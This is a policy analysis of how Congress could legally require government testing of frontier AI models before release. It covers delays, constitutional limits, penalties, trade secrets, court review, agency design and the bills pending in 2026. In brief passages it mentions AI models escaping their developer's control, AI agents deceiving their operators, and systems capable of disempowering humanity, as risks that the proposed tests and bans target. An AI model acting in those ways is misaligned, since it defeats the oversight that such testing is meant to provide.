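A statute could require developers to test their own models or to submit them for government testing. Company-run tests cost the government less, and the company's engineers know the model best, but those engineers have reasons to prefer a good result. If NIST publishes the method, a developer can train a model to do well on it. Government testers can keep their questions secret and use classified information about weapons, but they may need weeks to learn how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model. A statute could also require both, with the developer running a standard set of tests and NIST checking the results and adding tests of its own.

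Neither duty delays a release by itself. The chemicals law imposes a delay in a separate section, which requires a company to notify the EPA before it starts making a new chemical. For years the company could go ahead after a notice period, generally 90 days, if the agency had not intervened. Since 2016 the EPA has had to make a formal determination before manufacturing can start, as GAO noted in a 2023 report. The hypothetical rule follows the newer approach.

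Waiting for tests can lead companies to abandon a product. By 2005, companies had withdrawn their notices for more than 1,600 new chemicals, some after the EPA signaled that it would restrict the chemical. EPA officials said companies often gave up when the agency asked for tests and the market for the product was uncertain. Some of those chemicals were presumably harmless. The largest AI developers would not abandon a model over a month's delay, but a small developer with limited cash might.

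The statute also has to specify what happens after a bad result. If it only required developers to submit a model and wait for the result, a developer could release the model the day after NIST reported that it could help an amateur make a pathogen. Under the chemicals law, once the EPA has information suggesting a significant risk of serious or widespread harm, it has 180 days to act or publish a finding that the risk is not unreasonable. Despite this deadline, GAO's 1991 report found that the EPA had regulated none of the three tested chemicals that it had judged dangerous.

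Even when the EPA acted, it did not always win in court. It reviewed more than 100 studies of asbestos and in 1989 banned almost all products containing it. In 1991 a federal appeals court sent much of the ban back to the agency, partly because the EPA had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way of controlling the risk. Congress dropped that requirement in 2016. An AI statute that allowed NIST to block a model only after ruling out every milder remedy could lead to the same kind of court defeat, and the model would be obsolete before the case ended.

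A better standard would be whether the model gives people substantially more help with a specified kind of attack than they can already get elsewhere. The statute has to include this comparison with existing tools, because the outcome of a case can depend on it. Anthropic's main defense in June 2026 was that several less capable models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5.

The First Amendment limits release bans too. Developers would argue that a ban is a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs, which courts seldom permit. A developer that publishes its model's weights would have the strongest case, since federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech. However, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program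 did and not any ideas in it. The same reasoning would support holding back a model because of its hacking capabilities, but not because of the political views in its output.

A court might still treat the ban as a licensing system for speech. The statute would then need the safeguards that the Supreme Court required in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censorship board. The censor must either allow a film or go to court to stop it within a short, fixed time, and the court must rule promptly. The hypothetical rule lacks these safeguards because its waiting period has no end date. Congress could, for example, cap the wait at 60 days and require the government to ask a judge for any extension.

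### Access to the model and the company's records

A statute that gave NIST only the right to test "a model" could achieve little, because a developer could provide just the version it plans to sell, and the testers would then mostly measure its safeguards. For example, testing only Claude Fable 5, and not the less protected Mythos 5, would have revealed less about what their shared model could do if someone broke through the safeguards. The statute should therefore entitle NIST to a version without safeguards, the developer's own test results, and enough computing power to run the tests. It does not need to give NIST a copy of the weights if the testers can work securely on the developer's machines.

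NIST would also need a way to check that the developer had submitted the right model and counted its training operations honestly. The chemicals law lets EPA inspectors enter a plant after showing their credentials and a written notice. They may examine records that bear on compliance, but most research information only if the notice describes it. The EPA can also subpoena documents and witnesses, and a court can order compliance and punish anyone who disobeys.

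The Fourth Amendment restricts how the government may punish a refusal. A Los Angeles law required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and police could arrest an owner who refused. In *Los Angeles v. Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held this law unconstitutional. As the Constitutional Law Reporter (2015) explains, the owner must normally have a chance to have the demand reviewed by a neutral decision maker before facing a penalty for refusing it.

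Closely regulated industries are an exception, but the Court had recognized only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* observed that the five-to-four decision appeared to narrow the exception. The majority wrote that running a hotel posed no comparable "clear and significant risk to the public welfare." The government could make a stronger case that frontier models are dangerous, but the AI industry has no long history of close regulation, so Congress should not count on courts to add it to the exception.

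A statute could easily meet the *Patel* requirement. It could have NIST send the developer a written order and give the developer ten days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow it. The developer would face a penalty only if it missed the deadline or lost in court. With 30 days between submission and release, this review need not delay the tests much.

### Penalties

The statute would need to set a penalty, because without one a developer could treat NIST's order as a request. The chemicals law makes it unlawful to disobey a testing requirement and sets a civil penalty of up to $37,500 for each day of violation, before adjustment for inflation. Knowing or willful violators can also face criminal fines and up to a year in prison. A developer that released its model 30 days early could owe up to about $1.1 million in civil penalties, which is trivial compared with the roughly $1.6 billion in monthly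 sales of a leading model in the earlier illustration. A maximum civil penalty of $50 million a day would raise the total to $1.5 billion.

The Constitution affects who may impose the fine. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used an in-house proceeding to fine a hedge fund manager and his firm $300,000 for fraud, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that they were entitled to a jury. Ballard Spahr (2024), a law firm, describes two steps in the Court's analysis. A judge first decides whether the claim is "legal in nature." A fraud claim is, because people have long brought such claims before juries. If the claim is legal in nature, the judge then decides whether it falls within an exception for "public rights," which Congress may let an agency decide without a jury.

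Sidley (2024) notes that the Court did not settle how the rule applies to violations other than fraud. According to Patterson Belknap's *Supreme Court Decision in SEC v. Jarkesy*, later disputes would probably depend on whether a claim has an equivalent in older law and whether a penalty is meant to punish. The duty to submit an AI model has no such equivalent. It looks more like the workplace safety rules in *Atlas Roofing* (1977), where the Court allowed an agency to impose fines without a jury. But if a developer submitted false test results, the government's claim would closely resemble a fraud claim, and *Jarkesy* would probably apply.

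The chemicals law lets the EPA impose civil fines after its own hearing, so copying its text would bring this uncertainty into the AI statute. Congress could avoid it by having the Attorney General sue for fines in federal district court, where the developer could have a jury. Fines would take longer to collect, but a fast injunction matters more here, and a judge can issue one without a jury. The chemicals law lets district courts stop violations and compel companies to comply.

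### Trade secrets and published results

A developer that submits a model reveals valuable secrets, including how well the model performs, where it fails and perhaps how the developer trained it. The leading case on compulsory submissions is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the EPA health and safety data on its pesticides, and said the data had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. Congress then changed the law so that the agency could publish much of the data and use it to judge competitors' applications.

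The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay for destroying their value. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on the law in force when it submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking of property. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after 1978, because it knew the new terms and chose to accept them in return for permission to sell pesticides.

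Cases since *Monsanto* make it doubtful that notice alone would let Congress demand any secret it wants as a condition of selling AI models. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to let the government take part of farmers' raisin crops as a condition of selling the rest. It distinguished *Monsanto* by writing, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." Frontier models are harder to classify, because the government would compare them to pesticides, while developers would point out that people mostly use them for ordinary office work.

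The solution is to let NIST see companies' secrets but limit what it may do with them. Under the chemicals law, a company that wants information kept confidential must say so when submitting it and state that disclosure would probably harm its competitive position. The EPA may not withhold health and safety studies of chemicals already on the market, but publishing a study doesn't entitle it to reveal how the company makes the chemical. The agency must also release protected information when necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. An AI law could similarly have NIST publish what a model can do while protecting its weights and training methods. The law would also have to keep some test results secret, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone repeat the work.

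Too much protection also causes problems. According to the 2005 GAO report, about 95 percent of the notices companies filed for new chemicals contained information they claimed was confidential. The EPA suspected that some claims were unjustified but lacked the staff to challenge many of them. State officials who wanted the information for their own safety work generally could not get it. The 2016 amendments made companies substantiate more of their claims and let states see some protected information if they agree to safeguard it.

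If the statute made developers publish their own results, the First Amendment would apply to the required disclosures. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may generally require businesses to include purely factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising if the burden is reasonable. Courts have been stricter when a law makes a company give opinions on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism. A developer would therefore have little basis for refusing to publish its model's score on a standard hacking test, but a better case against having to label the model "unsafe." The statute could avoid most of this problem by having NIST publish its own findings, because the government would then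 be speaking for itself.

### Court review, money and staff

If the statute did not mention court review, developers could still challenge NIST's decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. They would normally have six years to sue, and they could do so in different district courts, which might disagree. An AI statute would work better if it sent challenges to one court and set short deadlines for filing them.

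Courts can throw out testing orders, as happened under the chemicals law. In March 2022 the EPA ordered seven companies to feed a solvent, 1,1,2-trichloroethane, to bobwhite quail and watch for effects on their reproduction. The companies' trade group sued over the quail test, and in July 2024 the D.C. Circuit threw out the order in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The decision was the first court opinion on the 2016 power to order tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA's Chemical Test Authority* (2024).

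The Act requires "substantial evidence in the record taken as a whole," which the court read as a stricter test than agencies usually face. The EPA had relied partly on spreadsheets, studies and cost estimates that it did not disclose until the lawsuit began. The court refused to consider them and found the remaining evidence insufficient.

The ruling matters for AI testing because much of the government's evidence is likely to be secret, as it is in the NSA's classified process for choosing covered models. If an AI statute copied the review provision from the chemicals law, and NIST could justify an order only with classified evidence, the order could fail for the same reason. Congress can prevent this by letting judges read classified evidence in private, as it did in the procurement law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. The developer should at least get an unclassified summary,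 or it will have no real chance to answer.

The solvent case also took more than two years. Several generations of AI models could appear in that time. A statute could require courts to rule within 30 days on any order that keeps a model off the market, although judges might resent the deadline and would have to learn a technical subject quickly.

The statute also has to fund testers. If NIST had too few of them and the wait had no maximum length, releases would be delayed. If Congress capped the wait at 60 days, developers could release models before testing was finished. Congress could appropriate the money or charge developers a fee. A fee "sufficient to cover the cost of testing" should be lawful under *Consumers' Research*, in which the justices refused to require a numerical limit on charges that agencies collect. A fee would also spare NIST from asking Congress for more money each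 time the number of models grew.

Hiring may be harder than raising money. The people best able to test frontier models can earn several times a federal salary at the companies that make them. Congress could let NIST pay more than the usual federal scale, but testers who hope to join a developer later may be reluctant to offend it. To prevent a similar conflict, the chemicals law bars members of the committee that recommends chemicals for testing from owning a substantial amount of stock in a regulated company while they serve, and from working for one for at least 12 months after they leave. Applying that rule to full-time testers would protect their independence but make the jobs even harder to fill.

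### A clear clause and a vague one

The following clause would authorize the hypothetical rule, with a cap on the waiting period:

> (a) The Director of NIST shall by regulation require any person who trains a covered model to submit it to the Director for testing at least 30 days before release.
>
> (b) No person may release a covered model until the Director reports the result or 60 days have passed since submission, whichever comes first.
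>
> (c) "Covered model" means an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Director may change this number by regulation, but only to cover models likely to give substantial help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or with making a biological or chemical weapon.
>
> (d) The Attorney General may sue in federal district court to stop a violation of this section or to recover a civil penalty of up to $50 million for each day it continues.

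A full statute would also define "release" and contain the provisions on access, secrecy and court review. A legislator who wanted to avoid arguments over these details might propose this instead:

> NIST shall ensure that advanced AI systems undergo appropriate evaluation before deployment, and may take all actions necessary to carry out this section.

The vague clause sounds at least as demanding, but almost every phrase in it would give a developer something to dispute.

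| Vague clause | Clear clause | What a developer could argue under the vague clause |
|---|---|---|
| "NIST shall ensure" | "shall by regulation require any person who trains" | The duty falls on NIST, which can meet it by offering free tests |
| "advanced" | "more than 10^26 operations" | A judge should decide what the word means, and this model isn't advanced |
| "AI systems" | "AI model" | The law covers finished products, so NIST cannot demand the model without its safeguards |
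| "undergo appropriate evaluation" | "submit it to the Director for testing" | The company's own tests are an appropriate evaluation |
| "before deployment" | "No person may release … until" | The evaluation must come first, but nothing makes a company wait for the result |
| "all actions necessary" | "The Attorney General may sue" | These words do not create a fine |

The government could answer some of these arguments. "Ensure" is a strong word, and NIST can hardly ensure that every system undergoes evaluation if any developer may refuse. A court might well accept that the clause allows NIST to require some kind of testing, which its present statutes do not allow. The ban on release would be much harder to defend, since the government would have to find clear authorization for a major power in the phrase "all actions necessary," which closely resembles the language already in NIST's charter.

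The words "shall" and "only" in the clear clause also matter. "Shall" means a later administration could not simply decline to issue the regulation, because an outside group with a sufficient stake could ask a court to order it. The 1984 ruling against the EPA shows how a mandatory duty can bind an agency that would prefer voluntary agreements. "Only," in the third paragraph, keeps NIST from lowering the threshold to reach models that are merely unpopular, and gives a court the kind of boundary it looked for in *Consumers' Research*.

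The clear clause could also delay testing. If developers learned to build dangerous models with far fewer than 10^26 operations, NIST would need a new regulation before it could test those models, which could take a year or more. Congress could shorten the delay by letting the director cover a particular model by order, with a published explanation and quick review by a court.

### One body or two

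The clear clause gives NIST most of the power, but Congress could instead have NIST write and run the tests while another body decides whether a model may be sold. Many people who favor a second body want an independent commission, whose members the president could remove only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court largely ruled out that option on June 29, 2026, when it held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

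The decision probably applies to any commission that regulates companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties." Issuing regulations, deciding cases and suing in federal court all count as exercising that power. On the same day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection from removal without cause because of its "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI commission would not have.

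Congress still has other ways to limit a president's control. It can require the Senate to confirm commissioners and forbid the commission to act without a minimum number of them. It can also require a supermajority, so that at least one member from the other party must agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may keep an agency from acting quickly or at all. The Election Assistance Commission, which needs three votes from its four members, had too few members to act from late 2010 until early 2015 and could not update its voting machine standards. If an AI commission could not assemble a majority, it would let every model through or, if models needed its approval, keep them all off the market.

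Congress might be able to give the testing side of a divided system more independence. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions," a passage quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. GAO already works this way. It reports to Congress, and the president cannot fire its head. A similar office could test models and publish the results, while an executive agency enforced the duty to submit them. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which concerned GAO's head, the office could not make enforcement decisions. Developers might also argue that running a compulsory test counts as executing the law, and no court has decided that question.

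Separating the two jobs helps even if the president controls both bodies, because testers who don't decide what happens to a model have less reason to slant their findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes Trump's June 2026 order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors and leaving final decisions to federal agencies.

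Congress could go further and use private auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' earlier proposal for an evaluation clearinghouse called for a federal body to accredit auditors and assign them to developers, so that a company could not choose a lenient one. Under *Consumers' Research*, private organizations may help in this way if they remain subordinate to the agency. In that case, a private company prepared the FCC's financial projections, but the FCC could revise them before they took effect. A private auditor could likewise recommend that the government hold back a model, but a public official would have to make the decision.

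The main arguments for one body are speed and expertise. Test results on a frontier model are hard to interpret, and the people who ran the tests will usually understand them best. A second agency might have to repeat part of the work or defer to NIST on nearly everything, and the separation would then mostly add delay. The two agencies could also blame each other when something went wrong.

NIST already works under divided authority on voting machines. Under a 2002 law, it helps write the technical guidelines and evaluates the laboratories that test the machines, while the Election Assistance Commission adopts the guidelines and certifies the machines. The federal guidelines are voluntary unless a state requires them. The weakness of this arrangement showed during the long period without a working commission, when NIST's technical work could not take effect because it needed the commission's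 approval.

On balance, two bodies seem better than one, provided that the enforcer has to respond to what NIST finds. Under the chemicals law, when the advisory committee marks a chemical for priority testing, the EPA has 12 months to begin the process or publish its reasons for not doing so. An AI statute could similarly give the enforcer ten days after a bad test result either to ask a court to extend the release ban or to explain publicly why it had not. The president could still pressure the enforcer to let a dangerous model through, but the enforcer would have to publish an explanation under its own name.

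## Which bills in Congress would grant that power?

Several proposals in Congress would require developers to undergo testing or outside audits, but none has become law. A House committee approved a bill about the institute in June 2026, but it would keep testing voluntary.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make government testing compulsory. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator could review models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would make large developers hire private auditors. Senator Todd Young's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senator Maria Cantwell cosponsors, and Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act*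 (2026) would write the institute into law without giving it power over companies.

| Proposal | Agency | Models covered | What it provides on testing | Penalty | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young-Cantwell, S. 3952 | The institute, with the Energy Department | Foundation models | Developers get "the opportunity to voluntarily test" | None | Senate Commerce Committee, February 2026 |
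| Obernolte, H.R. 9363 | The institute | "Covered frontier systems," which the director would define | "Voluntary agreements" | None | House Science Committee approval, 29–0, June 2026 |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | The institute and the Secretary of Commerce | Over 10^26 operations | Large developers "shall retain" a licensed auditor | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
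| Hawley-Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Energy Department | Over 10^26 operations | Developers "shall" take part in a federal testing program | At least $1 million a day | Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
| Sanders-Casar | New cabinet-level agency | Advanced AI and superintelligence | Development pauses until model reviews are in place | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Announcement by the sponsors, September 2026 |

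### Two bills that would keep testing voluntary

Young's bill would add a section on the institute to NIST's founding law. The institute would help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems, and would work from "publicly available or voluntarily provided information." NIST and the Energy Department would also run a program where developers could have their models tested. The bill specifies that the program does not require anyone to disclose information, and that the institute's work gives NIST's director no new enforcement authority. An earlier version cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk, but never became law.

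Obernolte's bill focuses more on national security. The institute would sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, in classified settings where necessary. Its director would have 180 days to define which models count as covered frontier systems, based on what they can do. That definition would mainly identify the models the institute hopes to test, whereas in a regulatory statute it would determine who has to comply.

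The House Science Committee approved the bill on June 25 with a few additions, including work on standards for AI agents and on trends in AI that does AI research. Most of the recorded disagreement was about resources. Roll Call reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year, while Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2026. Obernolte called his bill's figure "insufficient." He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap of 15 on experts hired under special pay rules, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

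### Would a statute for the institute bring compulsory testing closer?

The Commerce Department created the institute without a statute and could close it the same way. A law would probably make the institute harder to close and give it a claim on more money, so Congress would have experienced testers available if it later made testing compulsory. Obernolte's bill also invites the Secretary of Commerce to study whether the institute should become a separate agency within the department, and to recommend "any additional authority" it should have.

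Neither bill would give the institute any more legal power to compel tests. Under Obernolte's bill, a rule requiring tests would contradict a clause denying the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority." A government lawyer could defend such a rule slightly more easily under Young's bill, which denies new enforcement authority but doesn't mention rulemaking. Young's bill also puts the institute inside the NIST Act, where the Secretary already has a general rulemaking clause, while Obernolte's bill puts it in a different law, outside that clause. But even under Young's bill, the clause would support compulsory tests no better than it does today.

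A law that expressly makes the institute's tests voluntary could make it harder to claim later that the institute has an implied power to require them. Congress has described NIST's AI risk framework as voluntary but has not specifically addressed the institute's tests. If either bill passed, companies could argue that Congress had considered government testing of these models and chosen to make it voluntary. That argument would resemble the one in the tobacco case, where the Supreme Court read the FDA's general powers in light of six later laws on smoking.

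The worry is reasonable, but NIST has little implied power to lose, and a president who tried to compel tests under the Defense Production Act would have more at stake. Companies could argue that the president was defying the will of Congress, which is when presidential power is weakest under the steel seizure case. The government would answer that Obernolte's clause covers only what "this section" confers and that another clause rules out only new enforcement authority, so the president's powers under other statutes, including those over exports, would remain. I expect a court would accept that answer where the other statute is clear, and give the voluntary mandate more weight where it is not.

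The restriction on information could matter more. Under Obernolte's bill, no federal, state, local or tribal government could use what a developer gives the institute "to regulate an activity of such covered entity." Today the institute can test a model and report to BIS, the export control bureau, which can then decide whether to require a license. The bill would make it unclear whether BIS could still use those reports for that decision. BIS could argue that the clause protects only what the developer handed over, such as the model and its documents, not the institute's own findings. The developer would reply that the findings came from testing the model it had shared. BIS could still ask for the same information in a license application, because the bill does not change other reporting requirements.

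Young's bill raises a similar problem. Only the company and the institute could see a company's confidential material. The institute could share combined results that don't identify anyone, but there are so few frontier developers that officials could often guess whose model had done badly.

### The Great American AI Act

The Obernolte-Trahan draft would give the institute real regulatory work. It would also block some state AI laws for three years, which drew most of the early criticism. The two parts are legally separate, so Congress could enact the draft's duties on developers without blocking state laws.

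The main duties would fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. They would have to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways. These include a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

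Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, the developer would also have to hire an auditor licensed by the institute's director. The auditor could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would check whether the developer was following the law and its own framework, and whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks with the developer's safeguards in place. The director could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident. The Attorney General, or any state attorney general who had joined the scheme, could sue a developer that refused an audit.

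This comes close to compulsory evaluation, since a developer would face a penalty for denying the auditor access. But the draft requires an audit of the developer every six months, not a test of each model before release. A developer must publish its own risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" a release, so both could come out on the same day. After an audit, the developer must tell the auditor what it has done about the recommended fixes, "if any."

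The draft contains an indirect way to stop a release. A developer would have to comply with its own framework, so if it promised there not to release a model above some level of risk, a court could order it to keep that promise. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue binding rules on the "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" that developers use to manage catastrophic risk. The Secretary might try to use this power to impose a waiting period, but companies would object that Congress had not clearly authorized one.

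Because coverage depends on revenue, a startup with billions of dollars in investment but less than $50 million in sales would not count as a frontier developer, however powerful its model. The duties could start as late as a year after enactment and would expire three years after enactment, so developers might be subject to them for only two years.

The draft's wording could also hinder enforcement. It bars governments from regulating a company using information the company shared with the institute as part of the institute's duties, but those duties include reviewing audits and referring violations for enforcement. The government could argue that the ban doesn't cover audit reports because they reach the institute under a different section, but Congress would do better to add an exception.

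### Which state laws the draft would block

The preemption section would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." States could still apply their general laws and regulate how people deploy and use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a document from Trahan's office lists some of the affected laws, including a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data, and frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

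The draft's effect on a state law requiring a test before release is less clear. A developer would argue that the law regulates development, while the state would argue that it sets a condition on deployment, which the draft leaves to the states. If the developer won, the draft would block the state's testing requirement without requiring the federal government to test anything.

The preemption section also states that one of its purposes is to "allow the Federal Government to establish testing, evaluation, and oversight frameworks." A court would be unlikely to read this phrase as authority for compulsory tests, even if a lawyer for the institute argued for that reading, because it is a statement of purpose and the duties elsewhere in the draft are much more specific.

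Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did not justify overriding the states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

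### Bills that would compel developers directly

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the clearest language on compulsory testing. Each covered developer "shall" participate in an Energy Department evaluation program and, on request, hand over materials that may include its code, training data and model weights, and "no person may deploy" a covered model without complying. This ban would probably satisfy the major questions doctrine, because Congress itself would have imposed it. It also covers open models, since the bill counts publishing a model as deploying it.

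The bill would stop a developer from releasing a model if the developer refused to take part in testing, but not if the model did badly. The Energy Department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, and the developer could still release the model. The bill also doesn't set a waiting period or define participation. The department would argue that a developer hasn't participated until testing is over. A developer that had signed up and supplied everything requested would disagree, and a judge would have to decide without deferring to the department.

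The minimum fine is also small for the largest companies. A developer that released a model 30 days before complying would owe at least $30 million, compared with roughly $1.6 billion in monthly sales in the earlier illustration. A court might impose much more because the bill sets no maximum, but the bill does not specify who would seek the fine or how the amount would be set. It also has no process for challenging a demand for materials and no specific protection for trade secrets, a serious omission when the government can ask for the weights.

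As technology changes, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of a covered model, but under the bill it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. This protects companies from a sudden expansion of the program, but a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would stay outside the program until Congress acted.

Hawley and Blumenthal designed the program partly to help Congress decide what to do next. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including possible licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it.

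If the bill passed, the government could compel testing through the Energy Department, while NIST's institute would remain voluntary. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has secure facilities and experts on some of the most dangerous uses of AI. But two federal bodies would then be testing the same models, and developers would have less reason to spend time on the voluntary one.

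The Sanders-Casar bill goes much further. It would ban any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also ban any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency. Sanders's office compares the proposed penalties, quoted in Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'*, to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

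Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a slow testing program might have little effect on releases. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a slow start by the new agency would prolong the pause, so delay would hurt the developer and not the regulator. The definition of superintelligence would probably lead to lawsuits, because a developer and the agency could disagree about whether the best current models already meet it.

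### From Cantwell's framework to the December bills

Cantwell's position changed during 2026. In February she cosponsored Young's bill to have NIST develop voluntary testing standards. On October 7 she released a six-point framework in which NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test those models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) attributes the change to safety concerns that had grown sharply in recent months.

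The framework would bring NIST closer to being a regulator than Young's bill would, but it is a set of principles without bill text. A committee aide told Roll Call that later discussions would determine the enforcement mechanism, which might include civil or criminal penalties. It is still unclear whether a developer could release a model that failed a test, or whether NIST would enforce its own standards. The aide suggested that government experts might test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, while outside groups might test whether AI agents deceive their operators.

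*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more detailed proposals that had appeared by early December: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a notable change for Trahan from her June draft with Obernolte.

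Schiff's bill comes closest to the hypothetical rule but goes further. It would require a developer to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas the hypothetical rule only requires the developer to wait for a test result. Hashim and colleagues write that this requirement would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6, but the bill would make a license mandatory for every covered developer, including those that now decline to cooperate.

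### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends will expire, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The change puts Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, in line to become its chair. She could then hold hearings on her framework and decide which AI bills the committee considers.

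Republicans will still matter, since most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Some of their leaders have shown interest in regulating frontier models. John Thune, the outgoing majority leader, said in September that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He was negotiating a bill of his own, without Cantwell. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

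Congress may find it harder to agree on whether to override state laws than on testing. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Commerce chair, wants a role for "independent judges" of AI safety, but he also wants a federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws." Many safety groups oppose limiting state laws in exchange for federal testing. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organizations asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, and urged it to let states go further. One possible compromise is to override only state laws that duplicate a federal test, and only after federal testing has begun.

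President Trump may be a bigger obstacle. Kight and colleagues reported in September that he did not share Thune's view that Congress had a role. His administration has nonetheless kept pressing developers for outside checks. A White House body called the SI Force has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. None of the statutes discussed so far gives the White House power to impose that duty. Trump might sign a law granting that power, or he might prefer an informal arrangement that he can change at will.

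If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defense bill that contained NIST's current AI mandate, for reasons unrelated to AI, and both houses overrode the veto within ten days. Supporters of compulsory testing could try to attach it to a future defense bill, but they would first have to persuade the members who write that bill to risk a veto over AI.
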